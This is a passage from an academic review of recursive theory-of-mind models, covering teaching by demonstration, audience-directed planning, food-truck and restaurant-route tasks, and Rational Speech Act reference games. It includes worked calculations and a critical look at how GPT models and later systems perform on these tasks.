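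The weight κ sets how much the actor cares about informing the observer. If κ is 20, a move that raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.7 is worth 4 points, so she would make it even if it meant stepping onto a tile with a 2-point penalty. Over a whole path, the changes in belief add up to the difference between the observer's final and initial beliefs. Because the model discounts later rewards, the actor prefers to inform the observer early.

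Unlike the original, this version can balance doing the task against conveying the message. It can also handle long, repetitive paths and environments where moves have uncertain results. When the researchers reanalysed the data from the coloured tiles, the model explained people's paths significantly better than a model of doing alone for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

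People could have produced most of these paths without thinking about how observers infer goals. A teacher might visit all the safe colours simply because she wants the learner to see them. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Eighty people crossed a grid with red tiles, where they lost 10 points, and green "jumper" tiles, which sometimes carried them two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. In the showing group, participants had to let a partner know whether the jumpers were strong or weak.

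An actor who thinks her partner only counts how often the jumps work should jump more, but has no reason to risk landing on a red tile. If she thinks the partner also considers her intentions, a risky jump becomes useful. People would try to leap over a red tile only if they expected the jump to work, so the partner can infer even from a failed attempt that the jumpers are strong. The showing group jumped more than the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is better evidence for second-order reasoning than the detours and loops, because a risky jump is worthwhile only if someone will interpret it as a choice.

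The showing model fit the data better than the doing model in both groups, including the one that had nobody to inform. The improvement was much larger in the showing group, but the better fit in the other group suggests that the extra parameters also capture some ordinary behaviour.

### Acting for an audience

A performer may care only about what the audience believes. Chandra and colleagues used inverse inverse planning to make animations set in a kitchen, where a cube of cheese tries to reach one of two tiles. A robot can push the cheese, and may want to help it, hinder it or ignore it. A simulated viewer starts with all combinations of goals equally likely and updates its beliefs after every move. The program searches for a sequence of moves that keeps the viewer's belief that the robot is helping as high as possible throughout, rather than giving the robot a helpful goal and letting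 it plan. The same method can produce a plot twist, in which the robot seems to help for the first half and then turns out to be hindering.

The researchers had to require that the characters look rational and that the cheese succeed in about 60 per cent of its moves, as the rules of its world dictate. Otherwise the search could find sequences that persuaded the simulated viewer but looked contrived to people.

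They showed 98 people animations made in this way and others in which the characters simply pursued their goals.

| What the robot was meant to be doing | Viewers who saw this: planned for an audience | Viewers who saw this: ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Ignoring the cheese | 73% | 75% |

The gap for helping probably exaggerates the value of modelling an audience. In the ordinary animations, the two characters started at random positions and often never interacted, so the robot had no chance to look helpful. The new method could choose the starting positions and which of the cheese's moves succeeded.

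Another experiment avoids this problem. A hopping figure pulled a box up a hill, either normally or with mimed movements designed to make a simulated viewer think the box was heavy. Thirty-five people compared pairs of videos and judged which box was heavier. They chose the mime's box over an equally light box pulled normally in 95.7 per cent of comparisons, and over a box five times as heavy in 68.6 per cent. Only the movements differed between the two light-box videos, so the movements must have caused the illusion.

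These viewers did not know that the figure could mime, so they took its struggle to be real, as the first-order observer in the model does. People watching a mime in a theatre know that he is pretending and understand what he wants them to imagine. This takes at least third-order reasoning, which the model does not include. Roboticists use similar calculations to make a robot's goal easy to recognize, and Wang and colleagues built a task about routes to restaurants on the same idea.

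### Whether learners gain from knowing that they are being taught

In theory, a third-order observer should learn more from a demonstration because she can also draw conclusions from what the actor chose not to do, such as crossing the orange tiles.

Ho and colleagues (2018) tested this with the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. New participants each watched one path and judged whether each colour was safe. Half were told that the person who made the path "knows that you are watching" and was trying to show them the colours. The path mattered more than this information. Watching a path from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while being told about the intent to show multiplied them by 1.14, which was barely statistically significant.

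The instruction also showed no sign of helping more when it was true. Simulated observers who assumed teaching also did better, so the result is compatible with the model. But the instruction could have had the same effect just by making people watch more carefully. When the researchers repeated the test with the jumper tiles, paths from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and the instruction made no difference. They suggest that the instruction had little room to help because participants only had to choose between strong and weak.

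Studies of children give stronger evidence. In one study, which Ho and colleagues model in their 2020 paper, infants watched an experimenter switch on a light by touching it with the head, with hands either free or busy holding a blanket. When the experimenter had first looked at the infants and called them by name, the infants copied the head movement more often if the experimenter's hands had been free. Without this introduction, there was no detectable difference.

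In the model, an infant who knows that this is a lesson infers that someone with free hands chose to use their head for a reason, so the head must matter. If the person's hands were busy, the lesson is only to turn on the light, which the infant can do by hand. Greater attention is unlikely to explain this, because addressing the infants made them copy the head movement more when the person's hands were free and less when they were busy.

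In another study, an experimenter who was tidying up put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds explored the block for longer, and tried harder to pick up paperclips with it, if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" than if she had placed it there silently or appeared to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. According to the model, putting the block on the paperclips does nothing to tidy the table, so a child treats it as a slip unless they think the experimenter is teaching, in which case they conclude that she wanted to demonstrate the magnetism. In this study, though, the words may simply have made the children more interested. Ho and colleagues also applied the model to these studies after the results were known, and matched the general pattern, not exact numbers.

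*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026), by Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, found the same imbalance between sender and interpreter. Sixty people placed identical-looking keys on trays so that someone else could work out which doors they opened. Their placements correlated at 0.95 with a model that accounted for what the user would infer, and at 0.32 with one that only minimised walking distance. For the 50 people who interpreted the placements, the correlation was 0.95 with a model that assumed a helpful designer and 0.91 with one that just matched keys to nearby doors.

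The helpful-designer model's small advantage came from ambiguous layouts. In one, the key lay on a tray halfway between two doors. People thought it opened door 2, because a designer who meant door 1 would have used one of the trays on the left. When a sender makes a signal clear enough, the receiver can usually understand it without reasoning about why the sender chose it.

### When a learner wrongly assumes teaching

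Reasoning about the sender can also do harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that watches someone walk and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows the pavement is always allowed. If grass is also allowed, someone who is just walking chooses either with equal probability, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

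Suppose the robot starts undecided about whether grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers that probability to 0. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching therefore becomes certain of something that may be false. A robot that wrongly assumes she is just walking is only less sure than it could be.

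Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the two sides share the same payoff. They compare four pairings, from best to worst:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes doing.
3. The person just does the task and the robot assumes doing.
4. The person just does the task and the robot assumes teaching.

The first pairing is at least as good as the second because, in the first, the robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because a teacher, by definition, does no worse with this robot than someone who ignores it. The third is at least as good as the fourth because, in the third, the robot responds as well as possible to someone who is not teaching. So mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour is never worse than mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson.

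They then gave the human paths from the coloured-tile experiment to simulated robots and counted how often each robot's best guess about the three colours was right. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worst with people who were just doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. Ho and colleagues had tuned its model of teaching to these same paths.

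Milli and Dragan suspect that people differ in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. A robot that interprets every move as a message will misread people who teach less than it assumes, but estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. Milli and Dragan also found that a model can become better at predicting people's moves and worse at inferring what they want. This can happen because a robot distinguishes reward functions by comparing how likely a move is under each, and a model can get these relative likelihoods wrong while predicting most moves correctly.

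## Choosing routes on a grid: one recursive model tested on people and GPT models

In the models of showing, the observer is a calculation inside the actor's plan. Wang and colleagues treat the two as equals in a single recursion, where the odd steps are the observer's inferences and the even steps are the actor's choices. They built a task for each role. The actor's task is based on the inverse inverse planning that Chandra and colleagues used for animation, and the observer's is based on an earlier experiment about food trucks. Wang and colleagues gave both tasks to 75 people and three of OpenAI's GPT language models. They concluded that the GPT models showed social intelligence only at order zero, while people showed it at order two or above.

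### The original food-truck study

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) asked sixteen people to rate what a student wanted for lunch and what he had believed when he set out, based on his movements. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve his campus, but it has only two parking spaces. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near space, while a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, though no Mexican truck was there, and that he had probably expected to find one in the far space.

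In the model, the student gains something from eating at each truck and loses a little with every step. He sees what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and chooses his moves by softmax. The observer considers many combinations of tastes and starting beliefs, calculates how likely the path is under each one, and applies Bayes' rule. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. The most likely remaining explanation is that he was hoping for Mexican food. The observer's inference is first-order because the student is not thinking about anyone who might be watching.

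The researchers compared the model with people's judgments in 73 scenarios, after excluding five in which the student's path was irrational. In a second experiment, participants saw only a walker's path and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he looked at the north cart, walked to the west one and returned to the north. Participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east, which makes sense if he went west for Afghani food and found the cart closed.

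The table shows how closely the full model and three simpler ones correlated with people's judgments.

| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

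The model based on direction of movement matched people's judgments about beliefs almost as well as the full model did. But it needed weights fitted to those judgments, and in the second experiment it did much worse than the full model, even with 48 weights.

The model that ignored the effort of walking failed almost completely when inferring beliefs. If walking took no effort, the student would look behind the building whatever he expected to find there, so an observer could learn nothing about his expectations from the trip. People seem to treat effort as evidence of what someone hopes to gain by it. Observers, and researchers who want to infer how an actor was thinking, therefore need some idea of what the actor finds effortful.

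### Ranking five trucks from a path

Wang and colleagues made the observer's task harder. Their walker explores a five-by-five grid with walls and four parking spaces. One of the five trucks (X, Y, Z, M and N) is absent, in this case N. The walker sees only the eight squares around him. He never likes two trucks equally, and his tastes do not change. The participant sees the walker's whole path and ranks the trucks by the walker's preference, as far as the path allows.

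There are three types of problem:

- In an Intermediate problem, the walker stops at a truck, say M, before he has seen all the others. He must like M best of all five, or he would have kept looking.
- In a Last problem, he sees all four trucks and eats at the last one, say Y. He likes Y better than the three he passed, but he might like N even more.
- In a Previsited problem, he sees all four trucks and then goes back to one he had passed, say Z. He must have been hoping for something better than Z, and none of the other three was it. So he likes N best and Z second.

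Five trucks can be ranked in 120 ways. An Intermediate path leaves 24 of these possible, a Last path 30 and a Previsited path 6. The Previsited problems are closest to the original scene with the Korean truck, since in both the observer has to realise that the walker wanted something that was not there.

The reasoning in the Intermediate problems works only if the walker doesn't mind walking, since otherwise he might settle for his second choice when it is close by. Wang and colleagues rule this out by not penalising walking in the model and by having the walker set out to find his favourite truck. Baker's participants drew weaker conclusions when the student went straight to the near truck than when he had checked the far space first. A participant here who was similarly cautious and declined to rank M above trucks the walker had never seen would lose marks.

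### Four routes to a restaurant

The actor's task also uses a grid of five by five squares, this time with two restaurants. The actor knows where both are and prefers X to Y. She wants to show this to a cooperative observer through the route she takes, as early and as clearly as possible, while keeping the route short. Because GPT-4 was bad at planning routes on grids, the researchers made the task multiple choice, with four routes that all end at X:

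- Shortest goes to X as directly as possible.
- Avoidant keeps away from Y, which makes the walk longer.
- Reversed goes to Y first and then leaves it for X.
- Hybrid steps out of the way and back near the start, to signal quickly that the actor is not heading for the nearer restaurant, and adds as little distance as possible.

The researchers sorted the problems into four types according to the Hybrid route. The route revisits a square only in Types I and II, and it passes close to Y in Types I and III.

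They also interpreted the routes in terms of four "cognitive dimensions": rationality, perspective switching, counterfactual reasoning and cognitive flexibility. They judged that Shortest shows only rationality, Avoidant and Reversed show everything except flexibility, and Hybrid shows all four. They based these judgments on the routes themselves and did not test whether participants who chose Hybrid were more flexible in any other task. The scheme therefore restates which route they consider best and gives no separate evidence about how anyone chose it.

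### The recursion, step by step

The prior probability of a route, P(route), decreases with its length and is proportional to exp(−α × length). The larger α is, the less willing the actor is to take a longer route.

The next ingredient, M, measures how strongly a route points to a goal:

M(route, goal) ∝ Σ φ(route up to step k, goal) × exp(−βk)

The sum runs over the steps of the route. The stimulus intensity φ measures how strongly the part walked so far suggests the goal, and β sets how urgent the signal is. All steps count equally when β is 0, while the first few determine almost the whole sum when β is large. In the food-truck task, the observer sees the whole path before answering, so the researchers set β to minus infinity to make only the end of the path count.

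For the restaurant task, φ has two parts. The first builds up as the actor walks. A colouring rule gives each square a level for each restaurant, and a step onto a square at level ℓ adds exp(−θℓ), so θ sets how much the levels matter. The second is a pulse of size δ, which the actor gets for X when she steps away from Y. With the values the researchers mostly used, exp(−θ) = 0.99 and δ = 100, an ordinary step adds a little under 1 and walking out of the wrong restaurant adds 100, before the discount for delay. The large pulse can make Reversed attractive even though it is long.

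The calculation then follows the same chain of P₀, P₁ and P₂ as before, with routes as the actions. The difference is in P₀, which comes from M instead of from a plan:

P₀(route | goal) ∝ M(route, goal)

The observer starts by treating all goals as equally likely. For the food trucks, a goal is a complete ranking, α is 0, and the answer comes from an odd step. For the restaurants, the goal is X or Y, and the answer comes from an even step.

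The model has to rescale the probabilities after every step so that they add up to one. The printed algorithm instead divides by the fixed priors P(route) at the observer's step and P(goal) at the actor's. If it is followed literally, the second division undoes the first, and the second-order actor behaves exactly as if no one had made any inference.

M makes this recursion different from the one in *Showing versus Doing*. There, the observer works backwards from a model of someone planning a route, so what a route reveals follows from how people plan. Here, Wang and colleagues chose by hand what each movement suggests, though they call M a "natural" statistical relation between routes and goals. M also makes order zero ambiguous. The paper describes the zero-order actor as acting independently, according to the prior over routes. That prior is the same whichever restaurant she prefers, so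 an observer could not learn her preference from it. The recursion actually starts from M, which already measures how well a route works as a signal.

### A route choice worked by hand

Suppose X is two squares to the right of the start and one up, and Y is two to the right and one down. A wall fills the square one to the right of the start and one up. The actor can reach X in three moves (right, right, up) or in five by passing above the wall (up, up, right, right, down).

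To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces the colouring rule with a simpler one and leaves out the pulse. A move scores 1 for a restaurant if it brings the actor closer to that restaurant and 0 otherwise. Distance is the number of rows plus columns between them, ignoring the wall. The first move has a weight of 1/2, and each later move counts half as much as the one before, which corresponds to β = 0.69.

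On the direct route, the first two moves bring her closer to both restaurants, and the third brings her closer only to X. On the detour, the first move brings her closer only to X, the second takes her away from both, and the last three bring her closer to both.

| Route | M for X | M for Y | Observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (3 moves) | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.41 |
| Detour (5 moves) | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.67 |

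For X, M gives the direct route 0.55 and the detour 0.45. For Y, it gives 0.77 and 0.23. Rescaling each column of M to add up to one gives the observer's belief. If she sees the direct route, her belief in X is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.77), or 0.41. If she sees the detour, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.23), or 0.67 when calculated from unrounded values.

The belief of 0.41 measures how well the direct route works as an early signal. It is low because the route's first two moves don't distinguish X from Y, although anyone who watched the actor sit down at X would be sure.

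The second-order actor multiplies these beliefs by the prior for length. If she doesn't mind walking (α = 0), she takes the detour 62 per cent of the time. At α = 0.5, the two extra moves reduce the detour's weight to 37 per cent of its value at α = 0, and she also happens to take it 37 per cent of the time. At α = 1 she takes it 18 per cent of the time, although she reasons about the observer in the same way in all three cases.

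### What people and the GPT models did

Each of the 75 participants answered six food-truck problems, two of each type, then saw a solved Previsited problem and answered two more. They also answered one restaurant problem of each type, then saw a Type III example and answered two more. Forty-four people got the problems as text only, and the other 31 also saw pictures. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 got the text version of all 487 food-truck problems and all 500 restaurant problems, once without an example and once with one.

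The strictest score for the food trucks required everything that the path implies about the ranking, including where the absent truck belongs.

| | Without an example | After one example |
|---|---|---|
| People (text) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| People (pictures) | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.00 | 0.01 |

People did better, though without an example they still got more than half the problems wrong. The gap also depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues used two looser criteria: one required only the correct favourite truck, and the other only the correct order of the trucks that were present. Without an example, GPT-4 scored 0.72 and 0.64 on these, and people scored between 0.61 and 0.75.

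This does not mean that GPT-4 was inferring preferences as well as people. Someone who always named the truck where the walker ate, without considering what the walker wanted, would get the favourite right in every Intermediate and Last problem and wrong in every Previsited one. They would score 0.67 if the three types counted equally. The absent truck is a better test, and the GPT models had trouble with it.

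The example improved GPT-4's scores only on Previsited problems, the type it had just seen solved, but people got better at all three types. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that people learned something more general from the example, while GPT-4 mostly learned how to answer that kind of problem.

In the restaurant task, people tended to choose Hybrid, and fewer of them chose Shortest after seeing the example. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo strongly favoured Shortest, and the example made almost no difference. When the researchers fitted their model to the choices, GPT-4 showed a mixed preference for Shortest and Reversed. The fits for people varied considerably, but most fell in the region where the model favours Hybrid. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not seem to understand either task. In a small case study with GPT-4V, which accepts images, pictures did little to bring its choices closer to people's.

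### The test for shortcuts

To test whether a machine could do well on these tasks without any social reasoning, the researchers also trained T5, a much smaller language model. After training on all three types of food-truck problem, T5 got 96.6 per cent right under the strict criterion. When they left the Last problems out of its training, it got none of those right, but still got 81 per cent of the Intermediate problems and 96 per cent of the Previsited ones.

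The restaurant routes were easy to tell apart by shape. T5 could identify a route's type from the route alone 95 per cent of the time (94 per cent for Hybrid). A model could therefore learn to pick the Hybrid route without knowing where the restaurants were. In a harder version, T5 saw the map and all four routes and had to label each one. After training on all types, it labelled 92 per cent of the problems correctly. Leaving Type IV out of training reduced its accuracy on that type from 79 to 36 per cent, but leaving out Type I reduced accuracy on Type I only from 98 to 94 per cent.

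These results show that a high score after training on this dataset would prove little. They give weaker support to the broader claim that large language models rely on such shortcuts, because T5 was the only model the researchers trained. GPT-4 had no such training and mostly did not choose Hybrid, so recognising the shape of Hybrid routes cannot explain its choices. The best evidence that GPT-4 was matching patterns is that its improvement on food-truck problems did not extend beyond the type in the example.

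People could have used the same shortcut. They were told to signal a preference, and a route that steps aside and comes back looks more like a signal than one that goes straight to a restaurant. A participant could have picked the odd-looking route for this reason, without working out what the observer would believe after each step.

### Telling an actor's order from her costs

The claim that GPT models are at order zero and people at order two or above rests mainly on the restaurant task. This evidence is ambiguous because an actor can take the shortest route either because she hasn't thought about the observer or because she has thought about the observer and doesn't think the signal is worth a longer walk.

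In the worked example, a second-order actor with α = 0.5 takes the detour 37 per cent of the time. A zero-order actor who ignores the observer and follows the route prior with α = 0.26 also takes it 37 per cent of the time, so no number of observed choices between these two routes would let a researcher tell the actors apart.

Wang and colleagues' own results show the same thing with four routes. At order two, with θ and δ fixed at the values above, changing α and β can make any of the four the most likely choice. The researchers present this as a strength because it lets the model describe many kinds of actor, but it also means that a preference for Shortest is compatible with order two. Such a preference is also reasonable under the instructions, which call for a route that is both an early signal and short but do not specify how many extra steps a clearer signal is worth.

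The researchers' analysis of GPT-4's choices raises a further problem for their conclusion that it was at order zero. They used the same model to estimate α and β for GPT-4 and for people, then compared the results on a map of the route the model predicts at each setting. This describes GPT-4 as an actor who weighs distance and delay differently from people. To support their conclusion, they would also have needed to fit a zero-order actor and find that it predicted GPT-4's choices better, but they report no such comparison.

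GPT-4's preference for Reversed is also hard to explain as order-zero reasoning. An actor who ignores the observer and wants to eat at X has no reason to visit Y first. The researchers' scheme treats choosing Reversed as a sign of perspective switching and counterfactual reasoning. GPT-4 may have chosen it for an unrelated reason, such as misreading a map described in text, but then its choice of Shortest might not reveal how it reasoned either.

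The evidence about people is somewhat better. They preferred Hybrid even though it is longer than Shortest, so they were not choosing it to save effort, and they would have had no other obvious reason to choose it if they were ignoring the observer. This supports second-order reasoning, although people may have picked whatever looked like a signal. The results do not support "or above", because the researchers identify no choice that a fourth-order actor would make and a second-order actor would not.

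Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, state the general problem that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. They built a system that infers what simulated pedestrians want and believe from where they walk, and trained it on the simulator's record of the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences. They do not claim that anyone could recover those beliefs and preferences from behaviour alone. Nobody has such a record for people or for GPT-4, so experimenters have to change the situation to tell the possible explanations apart.

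One way to do this is to have the same actors walk to X when nobody is watching, which measures how much they mind distance when they have no reason to signal. The grid experiments on showing had such a comparison group, but the restaurant task did not. Another way is to offer two routes of equal length, one clearer than the other, so that α doesn't affect the choice. A third is to change what the observer can see. If a hedge hid the first few squares from her, an early step to one side would be pointless, so a second-order actor would stop making it, while an actor who had not considered the observer would walk as before.

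### Later models on similar tasks

The GPT models tested are now several generations old. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 987 problems on models from 2025 or 2026, but three later studies used related tasks.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave language models the pictures and instructions from all 78 of Baker's food-truck scenarios and compared their answers with the original participants' average judgments. The answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correlated with people's judgments at 0.52 for the student's beliefs and 0.45 for his desires. The correlations were −0.03 and 0.15 for GPT-4o, and 0.01 and 0.23 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

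A hybrid system did much better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the pictures and text into a formal description of the campus and the student, and a separate program did the inverse planning. When the researchers gave Gemini the same formal description and asked it to draw the conclusions itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so Gemini had problems beyond misreading the pictures.

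o3 did better in mazes where a player collected keys to reach a gem. In four of the five versions, its judgments of which gem the player wanted correlated with people's about as well as one half of the participants did with the other. The exception was a version in which each key could open several doors. There o3 scored 0.52, against 0.80 between the two halves of the participants.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, found a similar weakness in a text-based task. A man walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. As in a Previsited problem, the natural conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Asked to assign probabilities to 20 hypotheses about his tastes, GPT-4o gave this one 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per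 cent an even split would give. When GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and a program combined the estimates by Bayes' rule, the figure rose to 48.4 per cent. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers to this task for comparison.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the actor's side in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave six models goals such as making one character believe that another believes a third is in a particular room. The models could not talk to the characters, so they had to move people and objects to control which events each character saw. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, all of whom had passed two simple practice tasks. For goals that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48 per cent of the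 time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 per cent.

An actor who plans other people's beliefs this well reasons above order zero. But the task does not require the actor to predict how observers will interpret its choices, which the restaurant routes were meant to test. Slater and colleagues' characters go where they are told and believe what they see, without asking why the model moved a box or sent someone out of the room, and extra moves carry no penalty. GPT-5 therefore only had to predict what people would learn from seeing an event. Other tests measure how many layers of nested belief current models can follow. No one has tested whether these models would now choose the Hybrid route, or whether they would stop choosing it if the observer could not see the start of the walk.

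## Choosing words in reference games

Words have conventional meanings, which give the recursion a firmer starting point than movements do. Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what each movement towards a restaurant suggests. Linguists and psychologists study the recursion with reference games, in which a speaker has to get a listener to pick out one of several objects, usually with a single word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The blue square is the better guess, because someone who meant the circle could have said "circle".

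In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this reasoning into the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which has three steps.

**The literal listener** (L0) rules out the objects that the word doesn't describe and treats the others as equally likely:

L0(object | word) = 1 / (number of objects the word describes), or 0 if the word is false of the object

**The speaker** (S1) prefers words that would lead this listener to the right object, and words that are easy to say:

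S1(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(object | word) − C(word)))

C(word) is the cost of the word, which may depend on its length or rarity. The softmax parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best word. The logarithm is 0 if the word identifies the object and falls as the listener's doubt grows. For a false word it is minus infinity, so the speaker never uses one.

**The pragmatic listener** (L1) applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

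L1(object | word) ∝ S1(word | object) × P(object)

P(object) is how likely the speaker was to mean each object before she said anything.

The cost term matters because the listener's inference depends on what else the speaker could easily have said. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives the example of a man who complains that he has hurt his finger. People assume he doesn't mean his thumb, because he would have said "thumb". If he says he has hurt his toe, it could well be the big toe, since "big toe" is more trouble to say.

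### The blue square worked through

With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the speaker chooses among the true words in proportion to L0. "Blue" and "square" each describe two objects and score 1/2, while "circle" and "green" describe one each and score 1. Rescaling these scores for each object gives the speaker's choices:

| Object | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
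| Blue circle | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | – |
| Green square | – | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |

On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.5. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker would say "blue" with probability 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, so it gives the square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. A speaker who expects this listener says "blue" for the blue circle only 2/7 of the time, which raises the next listener's probability for the square to 7/11, or 0.636. Another cycle gives 0.652, and the sequence tends to 2/3. The first cycle, from 0.5 to 0.6, accounts for 60 per cent of the total increase.

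If all three objects are equally likely targets, a speaker who picks any true word at random and a literal listener succeed 67 per cent of the time. Replacing the speaker with S1 raises this to 72 per cent, and then also replacing the listener with L1 raises it to 73. With further recursion, the rate approaches 78 per cent. Half of the possible improvement therefore comes from the first speaker's choice of words, and a tenth from the first listener's reasoning about that choice.

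These proportions depend on α. At α = 2, successive pragmatic listeners assign the blue square probabilities of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.97, which approach 1 with further cycles. The first cycle still adds more than any later one, but less than half of the total increase.

### How well the model fits

Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 Americans, who each did one trial. Participants saw three objects and divided 100 points in bets among the possible answers. According to the supplementary materials, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use and 263 bet on which object a speaker meant. The other 276 bet on the object after learning that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Their bets supplied the prior, which Frank and Goodman called salience.

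The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. The listener correlation includes many easy cases, in which the word described only one object or was false of the object in question. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100 lowers it to 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, argue that even this is weak evidence about how listeners reason. Thinking about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17 per cent of the original items. They ran a larger version with 3,374 participants and compared RSA with a model listener that used only literal meaning and salience. RSA's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.87, but the literal listener fitted better. Speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. When one word was more informative, they chose it 97 per cent of the time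 if it named a shape and 89 per cent if it named a colour.

A replication that Sikos and colleagues reanalyse shows how hard listeners' choices are to interpret. The objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, with salience of 12, 30 and 58 per cent respectively. The green circle is the pragmatic answer to both "green" and "circle". Listeners chose it 64 per cent of the time after "green" but only 35 per cent after "circle", when the alternative was the much more salient blue circle.

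With those priors and α = 1, RSA predicts that people will choose the green circle 38 and 24 per cent of the time, and the literal listener model predicts 29 and 17 per cent. People chose it more often than either model predicts, which counts against the view that they simply followed salience. But the two observed rates average about 50 per cent, which guessing would also produce.

### Averages and individuals

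Franke and Degen gave each participant many trials to estimate how each person reasoned. The objects were robots and monsters with hats or scarves, and speakers could send only four messages: "green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" and "blue hat".

In a simple trial, the listener received the message "red hat" and saw a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The speaker had no other way to describe the robot, but could have called the monster a green monster, so the robot is the better guess. In a complex trial, the message was "green monster", and the objects were a green monster with a red hat, a green monster with a blue hat and a robot with a red hat. Two messages are true of each monster, so counting them doesn't help. As in the blue-square problem, the listener has to notice that "blue hat" would have identified the second monster, whereas "red hat" would have fit both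 the first monster and the robot, so the first monster is the better guess.

Franke and Degen compared three types of listener:

| Listener | Idea of the speaker | Simple trials | Complex trials | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | None | Guesses | Guesses | 30% |
| Exhaustive | Picks any true message | Solves | Guesses | 56% |
| Gricean (L1 above) | Prefers informative messages | Solves | Solves | 14% |

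The 51 listeners in the analysis chose the target in 77 per cent of simple trials and 57 per cent of complex ones. RSA with equal priors and α = 1 predicts about 60 per cent for the complex trials. The predictions of a version with fitted parameters and measured salience correlated with the averages for speakers and listeners at r = 0.997. Taken alone, these averages would suggest that every listener made Gricean inferences, with some errors.

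Franke and Degen used individual listeners' results to compare a model in which 95 per cent of listeners were Gricean with one that allowed any mixture of the three types. The data were more than 30 billion times as likely under the mixture, even though this comparison penalises a model for being flexible. The average of 57 per cent combined the results of a few people who solved the complex trials reliably and many who guessed.

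Speakers were more alike than listeners. The 50 speakers in the analysis chose the most informative message in 82 per cent of simple trials. Franke and Degen estimated that 84 per cent of speakers chose words for a literal listener, as S1 does, 12 per cent picked any true message, and only 4 per cent chose words for a listener who reasons about speakers. The data moderately favoured the claim that 95 per cent of speakers were like S1, by a factor of about four, but were strong evidence against a figure of 99 per cent.

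These estimates assume that each person reasoned the same way throughout, which is plausible here because performance barely changed over the session. The shares may not hold in ordinary conversation, where people know one another and have more information than the game provides.

### Repeating the cycle without end

If people differ in how deeply they reason, it would help to know what the deepest possible reasoner would do. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* for Shafto and Goodman's model of teaching by example. The same mathematics applies to words and objects when α is 1 and there are no costs.

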